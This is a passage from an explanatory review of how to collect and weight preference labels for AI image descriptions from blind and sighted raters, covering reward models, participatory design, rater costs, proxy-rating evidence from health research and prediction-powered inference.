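The sighted annotators' scores in VL-Guide mostly serve to test AI judges. To train its own judge, VL-Guide-S, the team had GPT-4o mini score about 1,570 further examples from 0 to 100 on seven similar criteria. Blind people's preferences therefore influenced the judge only indirectly, through criteria that the researchers derived from a few participants' ratings and GPT-4o mini then applied.

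Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers add a small scoring layer to a VLM and train it to predict people's ratings of ordinary captions and generated images. In the second, they freeze the VLM and use its internal representation of each example, a vector $z_i$, to predict the vector of scores $y_i$:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_i \lVert y_i - W z_i - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2$$

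Only $W$ and $b$ change at this stage, and $\alpha$ penalises large values in $W$ to prevent overfitting. This is a form of linear regression, so it is fast and needs little data. But it can only reweight what the VLM already represents. If a distinction matters to blind users but made no difference to ratings of ordinary captions, the first stage may discard it, and the second stage can't recover it.

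On general tests, one version of VL-Guide-S chose the correct caption over one with a planted error 98% of the time. The design cut computing time by 97.8% compared with a judge that writes out its reasoning. On VL-Guide's own scores for separate criteria, VL-Guide-S beat VisionReward, an existing model that also gives several scores. But the researchers describe its performance on their specialised data as limited, and suggest the cause is a lack of training data with reliable spatial detail from a blind user's point of view.

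The paper's tables compare only an earlier, smaller version of the judge with blind participants' ratings. That version agreed with the ratings barely better than BLIP-S, the metric it was based on. The claim that the final judge aligns strongly with BLV people's judgments therefore rests mainly on tests against labels from sighted raters, including Sightation's.

*PAVE* uses the same criteria to train a model that answers questions about video. It starts with EgoBlind, a collection of questions and reference answers about videos filmed by blind people. GPT-4o mini scored the reference answers, and Gemini 3.6 Flash rewrote those that scored below 85 out of 100. Four reviewers then checked the results against the videos. Some of the changes are clearly improvements. For example, the original answer to a question about whether it was clear to cross the street was "Yes". The new answer is no,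 because a three-wheeled vehicle is moving on the user's right.

The researchers then trained models with the reward

$$R = 2C + \frac{S}{5}$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $S$ is a score from 0 to 5 for how well the answer meets the criteria. A wrong answer can earn at most 1 and a correct one earns at least 2, so a fluent mistake can never beat a plain truth. This is a sensible safeguard for users who can't check the answer. But GPT-4o mini supplies both $C$ and $S$ during training, and supplies them again in the final test. For the best model, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 67.0% and the average "BLV Score" from 3.07 to 3.29, compared with ordinary training on the rewritten answers. The paper reports no ratings from blind people, so the second increase shows that GPT-4o mini liked the answers more. The criteria it applied came from a study of eight blind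 people who judged written descriptions of still photos.

### The missing comparison

Neither Sightation nor VL-Guide tests the effect of who supplies the labels. To test it, researchers would have sighted people and blind people separately label the same pairs, then train two copies of the same model, one on each set of labels, with everything else unchanged. A new group of blind people would compare the two models' descriptions without knowing which was which, and sighted people would count the errors. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

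Psychias and Gao come closest, with their audio descriptions of university lectures. They used DPO on 2,742 pairs, none of them labeled by a person. In some pairs, the preferred description was the one that followed a given rule. In others, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose after watching a 16-second clip. Across all the pairs it judged, Gemini reversed its choice 14.7% of the time when the two descriptions swapped places. Two AI models then compared the trained models' descriptions with those from before DPO. The blind and low-vision raters judged only a separate set of pairs, used to evaluate metrics. Psychias and Gao also fit one small model to blind people's choices, using three raters' labels and testing it on the fourth, but that model predicts preferences from existing metrics and doesn't write descriptions.

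Zur and colleagues retrained CLIP on a different kind of text but didn't change who rated it, so their result doesn't settle the question either.

It takes less work to check a sample of the labels with the intended users. *Focus Where It Counts* (2026) did this for a model's labels of the most important objects in a picture. Four men with low vision each looked at 30 images and ranked the three objects that seemed most salient. Their choices agreed well with the model's labels (kappa = 0.70). Only one person judged each image, so the study can't show whether the four would have agreed with one another. People with no sight couldn't do this task, and the objects that stand out to someone with low vision may not be the ones they need help with.

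The full experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If blind people preferred one model's description 60% of the time, about 196 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. For a preference of 55%, the number rises to about 784:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(P - 0.5)^2}$$

Here $P$ is the true share of comparisons that the better model wins. In practice, the researchers would need more than this, because one person's choices aren't independent of each other. They would also need blind people to label the training pairs. Each of Psychias and Gao's raters judged 400 pairs, so at that rate seven people could have labelled all 2,742 training pairs once.

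## Participatory design and collecting labels from blind people

A blind person who labels preference pairs helps decide which text is preferred, but usually has no say in what the texts are about or how raters should judge them. In VL-Guide, the researchers ruled out requests that depend on colour before any blind participant checked the list. Participatory design involves the intended users in those earlier decisions. It grew out of Scandinavian workplace projects in the 1970s, where trade unions wanted workers to have a say in the computer systems they would use. For image descriptions, it would mean blind people help choose the tasks, write the questions raters answer, and decide when a model is good enough to release.

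Disabled activists made a similar demand in politics with the slogan "nothing about us without us", which spread internationally in the 1990s. Accessibility researchers have since adopted it. *Disability-first Dataset Creation* (Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021) cites the slogan alongside calls to design AI with disabled people, not just for them. The paper uses "disability-first" to mean building a dataset to serve a disabled community from the start, instead of adapting a general one later.

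So far, researchers have applied this idea mainly to collecting data. In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, Tang, Li and Wu (2026) point out that disabled people typically supply the data but have no part in labelling it or designing the models, and give VizWiz as an example. They tried to change this for recordings of people who stutter by reviewing existing labels with AI professionals who stutter, writing and testing new labelling guidelines with such professionals and speech therapists, and then reviewing the resulting labels with the speakers.

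People who stutter noticed cues that other listeners tend to miss, such as changes in breathing. The guidelines therefore warn against trimming the silent parts of recordings, which is common practice. But people who stutter and therapists still often disagreed about the same speech. Blind people would probably also write better rating questions for image descriptions but still disagree about the answers. Their position is harder because they can't see the photograph, whereas someone who stutters can hear the recording.

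### Captions written by blind and sighted partners

In *What's in an ALT Tag?*, Muehlbradt and Kane (2022) addressed this problem by having a blind and a sighted person write each caption together. Six blind people each invited a sighted spouse, friend or roommate. In a two-hour session, each pair worked on 15 photos: five outfits from a shop's Instagram feed, five buildings, and five scenes from a trip to Ireland. Each set came with a purpose, such as writing for a clothing catalogue. The sighted partner usually began by describing the photo aloud, the blind partner asked questions, and the two agreed on a caption. The pairs finished 72 captions, spending about three minutes on each.

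The blind partners asked 198 questions.

| Subject of the question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute, such as colour, size or shape | 36.3% | "What color is the awning?" |
| How the photo is composed | 18.3% | "What is in the background?" |
| Aesthetics | 11.1% | "Is it beautiful or no?" |
| An action or intention | 10.2% | "Is she posing?" |
| Emotion | 9.0% | "Is it a happy picture?" |
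| A guess at the content | 6.3% | "Is she on the coast?" |
| Anything left out | 4.9% | "What else is there in the image?" |
| Something other than the image | 3.9% | "What did you say?" |

Most of these questions identify something the sighted partner had left out or hadn't made clear. A rating of two out of five for the same description would have shown only that something was wrong. The sighted partners also adjusted their descriptions in response to their partners. One woman described an outfit without its colours, then included colours for later photos after her partner asked about them. Another stopped mentioning fabrics because her husband kept leaving them out of the captions he dictated. Annotators who never hear from a blind reader have no way to make such corrections.

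The percentages depend on the photos and on who was talking. A set with fewer outfits and buildings would probably have prompted fewer questions about beauty. The partners also relied on what they knew about each other. When one blind man's wife exclaimed, "This is not Eddie Bauer!", he worked out that the clothes in the photo were for young people, which he would have had to ask a stranger.

Participants rated the difficulty of the task but did not rate the captions. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), the blind partners gave it an average of 3.5 and the sighted partners 2.83. The blind partners who estimated their share of the work put it at between 20% and 60%, and the sighted partners produced 69% of the words. This was partly because of the shared Google document the pairs wrote in. Text moved around during editing, and a screen reader could announce every change the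 other person made, so four of the six blind partners dictated instead of typing.

Five of the six sighted partners thought working together had improved the captions, and three blind partners thought the captions were better than those they usually encountered online. Nobody outside the pairs judged the captions, and Muehlbradt and Kane don't claim that the method produces better ones.

The pairs then tried to cut each caption by half. The sighted partners were more reluctant to remove content, and at least two insisted that every detail was essential. This complicates the Wikipedia study's finding that blind raters tended to favor longer descriptions, but these captions averaged 45 words, against 25 in that study, so there was more to cut. Shortening also introduced mistakes. One pair replaced a description of a small window with "keyhole window", which is a different shape. Another pair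 had written that a building looked as if it belonged in the Middle East, and shortened this to "Middle-Eastern style", which sounds more certain. Working with a blind partner doesn't prevent such errors, since only the sighted partner can compare the new wording with the photo.

### Objects that blind people filmed and named

A teachable object recogniser is an app that learns to identify a user's own belongings from a few photos or videos. It can then find that user's keys, whereas an ordinary recogniser would find any keys. *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset for developing such apps, with 3,822 videos of 486 objects. Seventy-seven blind and low-vision people chose and named the objects and filmed them on their own phones. The objects included white canes, braille readers and other things that rarely appear in datasets made by sighted people.

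The blind person is the better judge of these labels because the owner knows by touch which keys are hers, while a sighted stranger watching the video could write only "keys". Later users of the data can easily lose this information. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* reused 1,069 ORBIT clips covering 92 groups of similar objects. One of ORBIT's groups contains "my keys", "front door keys" and "house keys". A test that accepted any name from the group wouldn't show whether a model could find the right set of keys.

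Other parts of the work still required sight. A researcher watched every video to check that it showed the object and nothing private, which took about an hour per 100 videos. The finished apps also rely on sight, because they assume that users can look over the photos they supply for training, as Hong, Gandhi and colleagues (2022) note in *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers*.

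Theodorou and colleagues had difficulty collecting the videos. In the first phase, they asked people in the UK to film ten objects, eight times each, for a £50 voucher. They wanted 100 collectors but got 48. Only two people submitted ten complete objects, and 17 submitted none. Collectors spent a long time studying the instructions but still couldn't remember the filming techniques.

The team then checked how much of this work the models needed. Training on at most five objects per person lowered accuracy from 46% to 41%, which the researchers considered acceptable. Accuracy was about the same with four training videos per object as with six. In the second phase, they asked each participant for seven videos of each of five objects, or 35 videos instead of 80. Anyone collecting preference labels from blind people could likewise train on part of a first batch to find out which labels make a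 difference before asking for more.

However, the researchers misjudged what would motivate people. In the second phase, they replaced the voucher with a £25 donation to a charity, and several collectors complained that they wanted to be paid themselves. In the next round, a charity paid collectors directly and gave them technical support. That round brought in 957 videos from 31 people, compared with 423 videos from 21 people in the donation round. The support may have mattered as much as the money. The two rounds together still attracted only 52 people, short of the goal of 125.

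*The ORBIT India Dataset* (India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat of the exercise with 12 collectors in India, who filmed 76 objects, including bangles, hair oil and a rolling pin labelled "belan". The first ORBIT app ran only on Apple devices, but more than 90% of smartphone users in India have Android, so the team rebuilt it for Android and added a Hindi version. They held weekend group sessions on Zoom and told collectors within 48 hours whether their videos were usable. They kept the collectors' own names for things, even misspelt ones, unless a name was misleading.

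### Blindfolds and hidden images

Sighted raters are much easier to find than blind raters, but blindfolding them may not make them good substitutes. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015) found in *Stumbling in Their Shoes* that blindfolds and similar simulations can backfire, because they make people aware of how hard a disability is at first, and people then underestimate how well disabled people adapt. Silverman told CU-Boulder that a better simulation would also teach good strategies for adapting to blindness.

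For *Crip for a Day* (2017), 50 students, some of them disabled, tried simulations of low vision, hearing loss and dyslexia. Afterwards they felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless. They also felt warmer towards disabled people, but their attitudes to interacting with them didn't improve. *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs*, however, describes earlier results as equivocal, though it covers wheelchairs and crutches, not blindness.

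The main problem with simulating sight loss is that sighted participants lack practice at living with it. *Simulating Macular Degeneration to Investigate Activities of Daily Living*, a review of experiments that imitate the disease, explains that people who lose their sight learn to cope over time, so a sighted person's reactions to a sudden simulated loss may be exaggerated. It recommends giving participants time to get used to the simulation before measuring anything, but found no clear guidelines on how long that should take.

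None of these studies asked people to rate image descriptions, so we can only infer how their findings apply to preference labels. A newly blindfolded sighted person struggling with a screen reader might welcome warnings and slow explanations that an experienced blind listener finds tiresome. The blind participants in An and colleagues' study disliked that kind of caution in GPT-4o mini's directions. A simple experiment could test this by comparing the ratings of sighted people, with and without blindfolds, to those of blind people.

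Hiding only the image is milder and makes more sense, because sighted raters don't have to pretend to be blind. But they still read the text at a glance, and even with the image hidden, their ratings didn't closely match blind people's in either the study by Kreiss and colleagues or the one by Huh and colleagues.

### What a blind rater's time costs

Kreiss and colleagues report the time and pay for both groups. Each person rated 17 descriptions, plus two that tested whether they understood the questions.

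| | Blind and low-vision raters | Sighted raters |
|---|---|---|
| Time for most participants | 1.5 to 2.5 hours | 20 to 30 minutes |
| Pay | $75 | $6.15 |
| Pay per hour | $30 to $50 | $12.30 to $18.45 |
| Pay per description (excluding the two tests) | $4.41 | $0.36 |

A blind person's judgment of a description cost about 12 times as much as a sighted person's, because blind raters took 4.8 times as long (using the middle of each time range) and earned 2.5 times as much per hour. But blind raters also answered five open-ended questions after the ratings, while sighted raters only repeated most of their ratings with the image visible. The difference in time is therefore a poor measure of how much longer blind people take to give a rating, and a study without written answers could cost much less.

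Even at these rates, judgments of 10,000 descriptions would cost about $44,000 from blind raters and $3,600 from sighted ones. A university group would find it hard to raise $44,000, but the sum is trivial for a company that trains VLMs. It doesn't include the staff time needed to find participants and test the forms.

Other projects paid very different amounts. Garg and colleagues gave each participant in *It's trained by non-disabled people* a $20 gift card for a survey that took about ten minutes. India and colleagues offered 500 rupees (about £5), or six months' use of the app's object-finding feature, for work that took 3.5 hours on average. The cash payment works out to about £1.40 an hour, less than a tenth of what the Wikipedia study paid. Lower prices in India explain only part of the gap.

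**Labelling tools.** Accessibility can determine which type of question a study uses. Kreiss and colleagues used five-point scales, despite known problems with them, because accessible software such as Google Forms handles them better than the alternatives. They also tested the whole study for accessibility before sending it out. A form for preference pairs needs a heading for each text, buttons whose labels a screen reader can announce, and a quick way to hear either text again. Some people will still prefer to answer by phone.

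**Listening time and fatigue.** At 200 words a minute, hearing two 150-word descriptions once takes a minute and a half, so 400 pairs take ten hours without replays. Experienced screen reader users often listen much faster, but they still have to remember the first description while hearing the second. Developers can swap the order of the descriptions for half of the raters, let people save their progress, and spread the work out. Collectors in India usually filmed one or two objects per session over about three weeks.

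Garg and colleagues recruited respondents through two national organisations for blind people and their own mailing lists. Paid online surveys attract bots and duplicate entries, and the team removed 11 of 97 responses after checking them. They also required respondents to give the email address that had received the invitation, which is a better safeguard than a visual puzzle because a puzzle would keep out blind people as well as bots.

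Blind people who contribute photos or videos may not know that private information is visible in them. India and colleagues found personal information, such as identity cards and family photographs, in 68 of their 587 videos. They masked it by hand, and had asked for new recordings when too many faces appeared. Masking hides private material from the public, but the reviewer still has to see it. A written description can also reveal a name or a diagnosis, so raters who judge only text may still learn private details about the person who took the photo.

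### Feedback from apps that people already use

Developers could avoid much of this expense by collecting opinions inside a working app. Of the 86 people in Garg and colleagues' survey, 77% used Be My AI, the assistant in the Be My Eyes app, to identify products, and 70% used Microsoft's Seeing AI. Through such an app, developers can ask whether a description helped while the user is still holding the object. The user chose the photo and has a real purpose, so nobody has to imagine what a blind person might want. Theodorou and colleagues suggest adding experimental features to existing apps and letting people donate data through them.

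Such ratings have two serious biases. Users can't report errors that they haven't noticed, and people who are annoyed may be more likely to respond. Suppose an app produces 1,000 descriptions, of which 100 leave out what the user needed and another 100 contain a false detail that the user can't detect. Users respond to 30% of the omissions, always with a thumbs-down, and to 5% of everything else, always with a thumbs-up. The developer receives 30 negative and 45 positive ratings. These suggest a failure rate of 40%, when the true rate is 20%, and five of the false descriptions count as successes. (All of these numbers are invented.)

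Be My Eyes could partly correct for undetected errors by using its volunteers' answers. If someone sends a photo to the AI and then calls a sighted volunteer about the same thing, the volunteer's answer may reveal a mistake. Half of Garg's respondents used remote sighted help to identify products at least once a week, so there should be plenty of such cases. These cases wouldn't be typical, since people may call when a mistake would be dangerous or when the AI has already failed. The company would also need permission to use private calls this way. People who depend on an app aren't entirely free to refuse, so those who do refuse should keep all its features.

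### Who takes part and what they can change

The people who join these projects differ from most blind people in predictable ways. All six blind participants in Muehlbradt and Kane's study had degrees. The first ORBIT collectors seemed to be older and already keen users of AI apps. In India, 11 of the 12 collectors came from the largest cities and ten had degrees. To take part, they needed at least a year's experience with TalkBack, Android's screen reader. This rule makes sense for a demanding task, but it excludes the people who have the most trouble with the technology.

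An unrepresentative group can do more damage by setting the criteria than by only supplying ratings. One unusual rater among 20 affects a twentieth of the labels, while one unusual person who helps write the scoring guide can affect all of them. VL-Guide and *PAVE*, for example, both rely on criteria from the same eight people. This is a reason to test a draft guide with blind people who had no part in writing it, but not to leave the guide to sighted researchers, who are even less representative of blind users.

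Developers can also consult blind people and then build what they had already planned. Theodorou and colleagues warn against "drive-by" data collection, in which people's work disappears into a "dark hole" and they never see any benefit from it. A practical test is to ask what the developers did differently because of the participants. ORBIT passes in some respects, since collectors' difficulties led to simpler instructions and fewer videos, but the researchers had decided to work on teachable object recognition before recruiting anyone. Three collectors in India had access to the feature that finds objects, and the two whom India and colleagues interviewed liked the idea but had not used it.

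## Whose judgments preference data should encode

A developer who has recruited enough blind raters still has to decide how much weight to give their labels. The developer could let blind users decide everything, rely on trained sighted raters, give each group only the questions it can answer, or have the model learn what each user wants. The choice matters most where the groups disagree, as they did about commentary on charts.

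### The case for blind users

The simplest argument for letting blind users decide is that the descriptions are for them. They face the consequences of a bad description, and they know from daily use which failures are annoying and which are dangerous. A sighted rater who tries to predict what a blind person would want can at best give the same answer the blind person would have given.

Blind raters can't see the picture, so they may prefer a description that reads well but is wrong. This justifies having sighted people check the facts, but it is a weak reason to take the final choice away from blind people. Sighted checkers could first mark every error in both descriptions, and blind raters could then choose between them. The raters would know more than users normally do, and could decide for themselves whether a wrong colour matters.

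There is also slight evidence that blind raters can recognise a better text without this help. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* reports that participants in the second round of the user study behind VL-Guide consistently preferred descriptions that a person had edited, without being told which ones those were. Only four people took part, and the editing may have improved the style as well as the facts.

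A harder objection to answer is that people's preferences depend on what they are used to. Someone who has spent years hearing that an image may contain a tree might be delighted with a mediocre paragraph, or might have stopped wanting details that no description ever gave. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. The man who learned in an interview that his connector had a lightning bolt printed on it had never asked for that detail. VizWiz's most active users asked far more often for text to be read out once they had some experience.

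But replacing blind raters with sighted ones doesn't solve this problem, because sighted people's expectations come from captions beside pictures they can see. It makes more sense to let blind raters experience better descriptions before they choose, for example by using each of two styles for a week. If someone still prefers the shorter style after that, their preference is hard to dismiss as a result of low expectations.

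### The case for trained sighted raters

Sighted raters are plentiful and can check a description against the image, and their ratings of Wikipedia image descriptions correlated with blind people's. Elisa Kreiss told Stanford HAI that knowing about this correlation will help in designing future systems. Kang and colleagues were more cautious. They noted that nobody knows whether the agreement extends to other qualities or to much larger collections, but they went on to train models on sighted raters' labels.

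Training sighted raters could remove biases that researchers know about, for instance by telling raters not to reward commentary on charts, but it is less likely to remove biases that nobody has identified. Even the sighted teachers in Kang's study, who had far more preparation than a training course could offer, misjudged which descriptions their blind colleagues would find useful.

Whether sighted raters are good enough depends largely on how far their average is from blind users' average, because more sighted raters can't close that gap. Suppose a developer wants to know how blind users would rate a model's descriptions on average. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of blind people's ratings and $d$ the gap between the two groups' averages. The average of $n$ independent blind ratings has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, while an unlimited supply of sighted ratings has a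 squared error of $d^2$. The blind sample is therefore more accurate when

$$n > \left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

If the gap between sighted and blind ratings is a fifth of a standard deviation, 26 blind ratings are better than a million sighted ones. If the gap is a fiftieth of a standard deviation, the developer would need more than 2,500 blind ratings to do better, so sighted raters are the sensible choice.

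### How patients and proxies rate the same life

Health researchers also have to decide whose ratings to use, and they have measured how much ratings differ between groups. In one common method, people say how many of their remaining years they would give up to be healthy. Someone who would give up three years out of ten values their present life at 0.7, where 1 is perfect health. *The Burden of Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 2005) compared answers from 82 people with this disease, which damages central vision, with answers from people who imagined having it.

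| Severity | Patients | Ophthalmologists | Other clinicians | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Moderate | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

For mild disease, the ophthalmologists' average was 0.15 above the patients', whose answers had a standard deviation of 0.19. By the formula above, two patients would be a better guide to the average patient than any number of ophthalmologists. The direction of the error is also hard to predict. The ophthalmologists underestimated how much poor sight affects people's lives, while Silverman's blindfold studies suggest that people overestimate the effect of blindness.

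Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Disparities between Ophthalmologists and Patients in Estimating Quality of Life*, found a similar gap in Shanghai. The 109 patients, who had eye damage from diabetes, averaged 0.81, while two ophthalmologists who imagined themselves in each patient's position averaged 0.93. Zhu and colleagues report no significant correlation between the two sets of values, but their threshold for significance was an $R^2$ of at least 0.70, far stricter than usual. Their published averages, standard deviations and test statistic imply a correlation of about 0.8, so the doctors could tell which patients were worse off but underestimated how badly off they were.

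Relatives' ratings can match patients' on average and still misjudge individual patients. Giesinger, Golser and colleagues (2009), in *Do neurooncological patients and their significant others agree on quality of life*, had 42 people with brain tumours and their relatives fill in the same questionnaire separately. On emotional functioning, scored from 0 to 100, the two groups' averages differed by only 2.3 points, but the correlation between patients' and relatives' scores was 0.31 and only 14% of pairs were within five points of each other. The correlation was 0.79 for physical functioning, which relatives can observe, and 0.26 for social functioning.

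A developer who wants to rank descriptions needs raters who order them correctly, as the ophthalmologists did. To decide whether a model is good enough to release, the developer also needs the raters' scores to be at the right level, which a correlation does not measure.

Health economists still disagree about whose values to use. The review *Whom should we ask?* found that the two sides make similar complaints about each other's preferred raters. Some argue that patients have adapted to their condition and focus on the wrong things, and others that healthy people can't imagine the condition properly. British and Dutch agencies use the public's values, while a Swedish one prefers patients', according to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*. One argument for using the public's values is that the public pays for health care, but sighted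 raters have no comparable claim to decide what blind people hear.

### Giving each group the questions it can answer

Giesinger's results support dividing the work so that proxies rate what they can observe. For image descriptions, sighted raters would check the facts and blind raters would judge usefulness, length and clarity, much as Kang and colleagues arranged it.

The developer then has to combine the answers. Simply averaging a factuality score with a usefulness score assumes that a point of one is worth a point of the other, and neither group has said so. A better reward would use the probability and cost of an error:

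$$R = (1-q)\,U - q\,c$$

A description's score is $(1-q)U - qc$, where $q$ is sighted raters' estimate of the probability of a serious falsehood, and blind users supply $U$, the description's usefulness if true, and $c$, the harm it does if false. For example, with invented numbers, one description of a tin says "pears", with $q = 0.1$ and $U = 3$, and another says only "fruit", with $q = 0.01$ and $U = 1$. If $c$ is 5, "pears" scores 2.2 and "fruit" 0.94. If someone in the house is allergic to peaches and $c$ is 50, "pears" scores −2.3 and "fruit" 0.49. The change in $c$ makes "fruit" the better description, even though the sighted raters' labels are the same in both cases.

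Some questions can't be left to sighted raters or blind users alone. Judging whether a description conveys why a photo is funny takes both sight and an understanding of what a blind reader would make of the joke, so a blind and a sighted person might have to label the description together. The person in a photo is a better authority on their own gender or race than either group of raters.

### Adapting to each user

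Blind people differ so much in what they want from image descriptions that a model trained on even a perfect measure of their average preference would give some of them the wrong description. A model that learns from each person's choices could avoid this.

A new user hasn't made any choices yet, so the model needs a default based on somebody's judgment. Learning from individuals can also reinforce their mistakes, such as trusting descriptions because they sound certain. A developer can avoid this by personalising length, order and subject matter while applying the same standard of accuracy to everyone.

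A user's early choices can narrow the descriptions they hear later. Someone who skips descriptions of clothes for a month may never hear about clothes again, and so never find out that those descriptions have improved. The software could occasionally offer descriptions outside what the user usually chooses, and it should let them inspect and reset the preferences it has stored. These records also need protection because they can reveal a lot about a person's sight and health.

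### Weights, separate models and juries

Giving blind raters' labels more weight is the easiest way to increase their influence. If 100 labels out of 1,000 come from blind people and the developer wants the two groups to count equally, each blind label has to count nine times. This makes the result less precise. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted labels that would be as precise:

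$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(900 + 100 \times 9)^2}{900 + 100 \times 81} = 360$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of label $i$. A blind rater's careless answers also count nine times. Equal influence is an arbitrary target, since it gives sighted people half the say in descriptions meant for blind people.

Training a separate reward model for each group keeps disagreements between the groups visible. The developer can find the descriptions on which the two models differ most and ask blind users about those. If there are few labels from blind users, it would help to start from the sighted raters' model and adjust it. Adding the two models' scores is riskier because Bradley-Terry scores have no common unit. If members of a group disagree with one another, their model's scores are closer together and have less influence on the total. Blind readers of charts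 agreed with each other less than sighted readers did, so simple addition could unintentionally give blind users' preferences less weight.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for predicting how each rater would label a new item. The developer chooses a jury's make-up, such as six men and six women. The software repeatedly draws matching jurors from the people who labelled the dataset, predicts each one's answer, and reports the typical verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. Because the method models raters individually, its predictions can differ between members of the same group.

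Gordon and colleagues tested how the choice of jury affects verdicts on offensive online comments. Eighteen moderators chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original dataset would have supplied. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments, so the choice of jury matters, but this doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. The method's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody.

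For image descriptions, a developer could choose a jury of, for example, eight members who have been blind from birth and four who lost their sight as adults. The dataset would need enough ratings from people in each group to predict their answers, and most existing datasets have very few. The jurors would also need sighted people to check the descriptions for accuracy, which the comment raters didn't need because they could all read the comments. The developer still picks the jury, so blind people should have a say in choosing it.

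### Correcting sighted ratings with a small blind sample

Sometimes a developer only needs an average, such as the average rating blind users would give a new model's descriptions. Sighted ratings can then be useful even if they are badly biased, provided that blind people rate a random sample of the same descriptions, which is used to correct the bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this method for the predictions of AI models, but it works for any substitute that is easier to collect than the real measurement. Survey statisticians had long used equivalent formulas.

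Suppose both groups rate $n$ descriptions, and sighted people alone rate another $N$. The estimate of the average blind rating is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar F_N - \bar F_n)$$

$\bar Y_n$ and $\bar F_n$ are the blind and sighted raters' averages for the shared sample, and $\bar F_N$ is the sighted raters' average for the rest. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the sighted ratings count. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) showed how to choose $\lambda$ from the data.

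For example, suppose blind raters give the shared sample an average of 3.1, while sighted raters give it 3.8 and the rest 3.6. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is $3.1 + 0.5(3.6 - 3.8) = 3.0$. The sighted raters' much greater generosity doesn't distort the estimate, because only the difference between their two averages enters the formula. That difference suggests the sample happened to be slightly better than the rest.

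If $N$ is unlimited, $\bar F_N$ has no random error, and the variance of the estimate is the variance of $Y - \lambda F$ divided by $n$:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda r\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F + \lambda^2\sigma_F^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_F$ are the standard deviations of the blind and sighted ratings, and $r$ is their correlation. The variance is smallest when $\lambda = r\sigma_Y/\sigma_F$, and substituting this gives

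$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\,(1 - r^2)$$

Blind ratings alone would have a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$. Adding the sighted ratings multiplies this by $1 - r^2$, so $n$ blind ratings give the same precision as $n/(1-r^2)$ would alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when the number of sighted ratings, $N$, is limited, the factor is $1 - r^2N/(n+N)$. The table shows how many blind ratings alone would match the precision of 200 combined with sighted ratings, for some of the correlations found so far.

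| Substitute for blind ratings | Correlation | Worth with unlimited substitute ratings | Worth with 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best retrained CLIP, overall quality | 0.29 | 218 | 217 |
| Sighted raters, overall quality | 0.5 | 267 | 259 |
| Sighted raters, fit with article, image shown | 0.67 | 363 | 338 |
| Sighted raters, fit with article, image hidden | 0.82 | 610 | 514 |

For overall quality, even unlimited sighted ratings add the equivalent of only 67 ratings from blind users. The large gain at a correlation of 0.82 is for ratings of how well the picture suits the article, which developers care about less. At the prices Kreiss and colleagues paid, the sighted ratings for the last column would cost $792. They would replace about $260 worth of ratings from blind users at a correlation of 0.5, and about $1,390 worth at 0.82. Sighted ratings that already exist are worth using at either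 correlation.

These figures hold only if, among other things, the shared sample is a random selection from the whole collection, so the developer can't give blind raters only the short or easy descriptions.

The correlation must also be for the kind of rating the developer collects. The published figures compare averages of about four people per description, and single ratings are noisier. If two blind raters correlate at 0.3, a correlation of 0.5 with the average of four blind people falls to about 0.34 with one person's rating, and adding sighted ratings makes 200 single blind ratings worth only 227. Sighted ratings can't remove the noise in blind ones. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) explain this limit in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, where they used the same approach to combine automatic metrics with human ratings of summaries and answers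 and saved only 7% to 13% of the cost. When people corrected a summary instead of scoring it, and the researchers measured how much they edited, the noise fell by a factor of three.

The calculation also treats every rating as independent, which is wrong if a few people supply them all. Suppose a tenth of the variance comes from some blind raters being stricter than others, and ten people rate 20 descriptions each. Their 200 ratings provide as much information as 69 independent ones, and adding unlimited sighted ratings with a correlation of 0.5 raises that to 75. Spreading the 200 ratings over 40 blind people instead raises it to 143 without any sighted ratings.

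Finally, the developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from the small sample, and a poor estimate can make the result worse than ignoring the sighted ratings. Angelopoulos and colleagues' claim that their method always improves on using the blind sample alone holds only for large samples, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch*. For normally distributed ratings and unlimited $N$, the method improves on the blind sample only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.07 for 200 descriptions and 0.35 for ten. The usual confidence intervals can also be too narrow, and *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends intervals based on repeated resampling when the sample is small.

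To find out which of two models is better, a developer needs the correlation between how much higher sighted raters score one model than the other and how much higher blind users do. This may be much lower than the correlation between the two groups' ratings themselves. If it is 0.2, adding sighted ratings to 200 blind comparisons gives an estimate only as precise as about 208 blind comparisons would give alone.

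Correcting an average doesn't correct the individual labels used for training. Angelopoulos and colleagues do extend the method to fitting some models, by adjusting the loss in the same way as the average:

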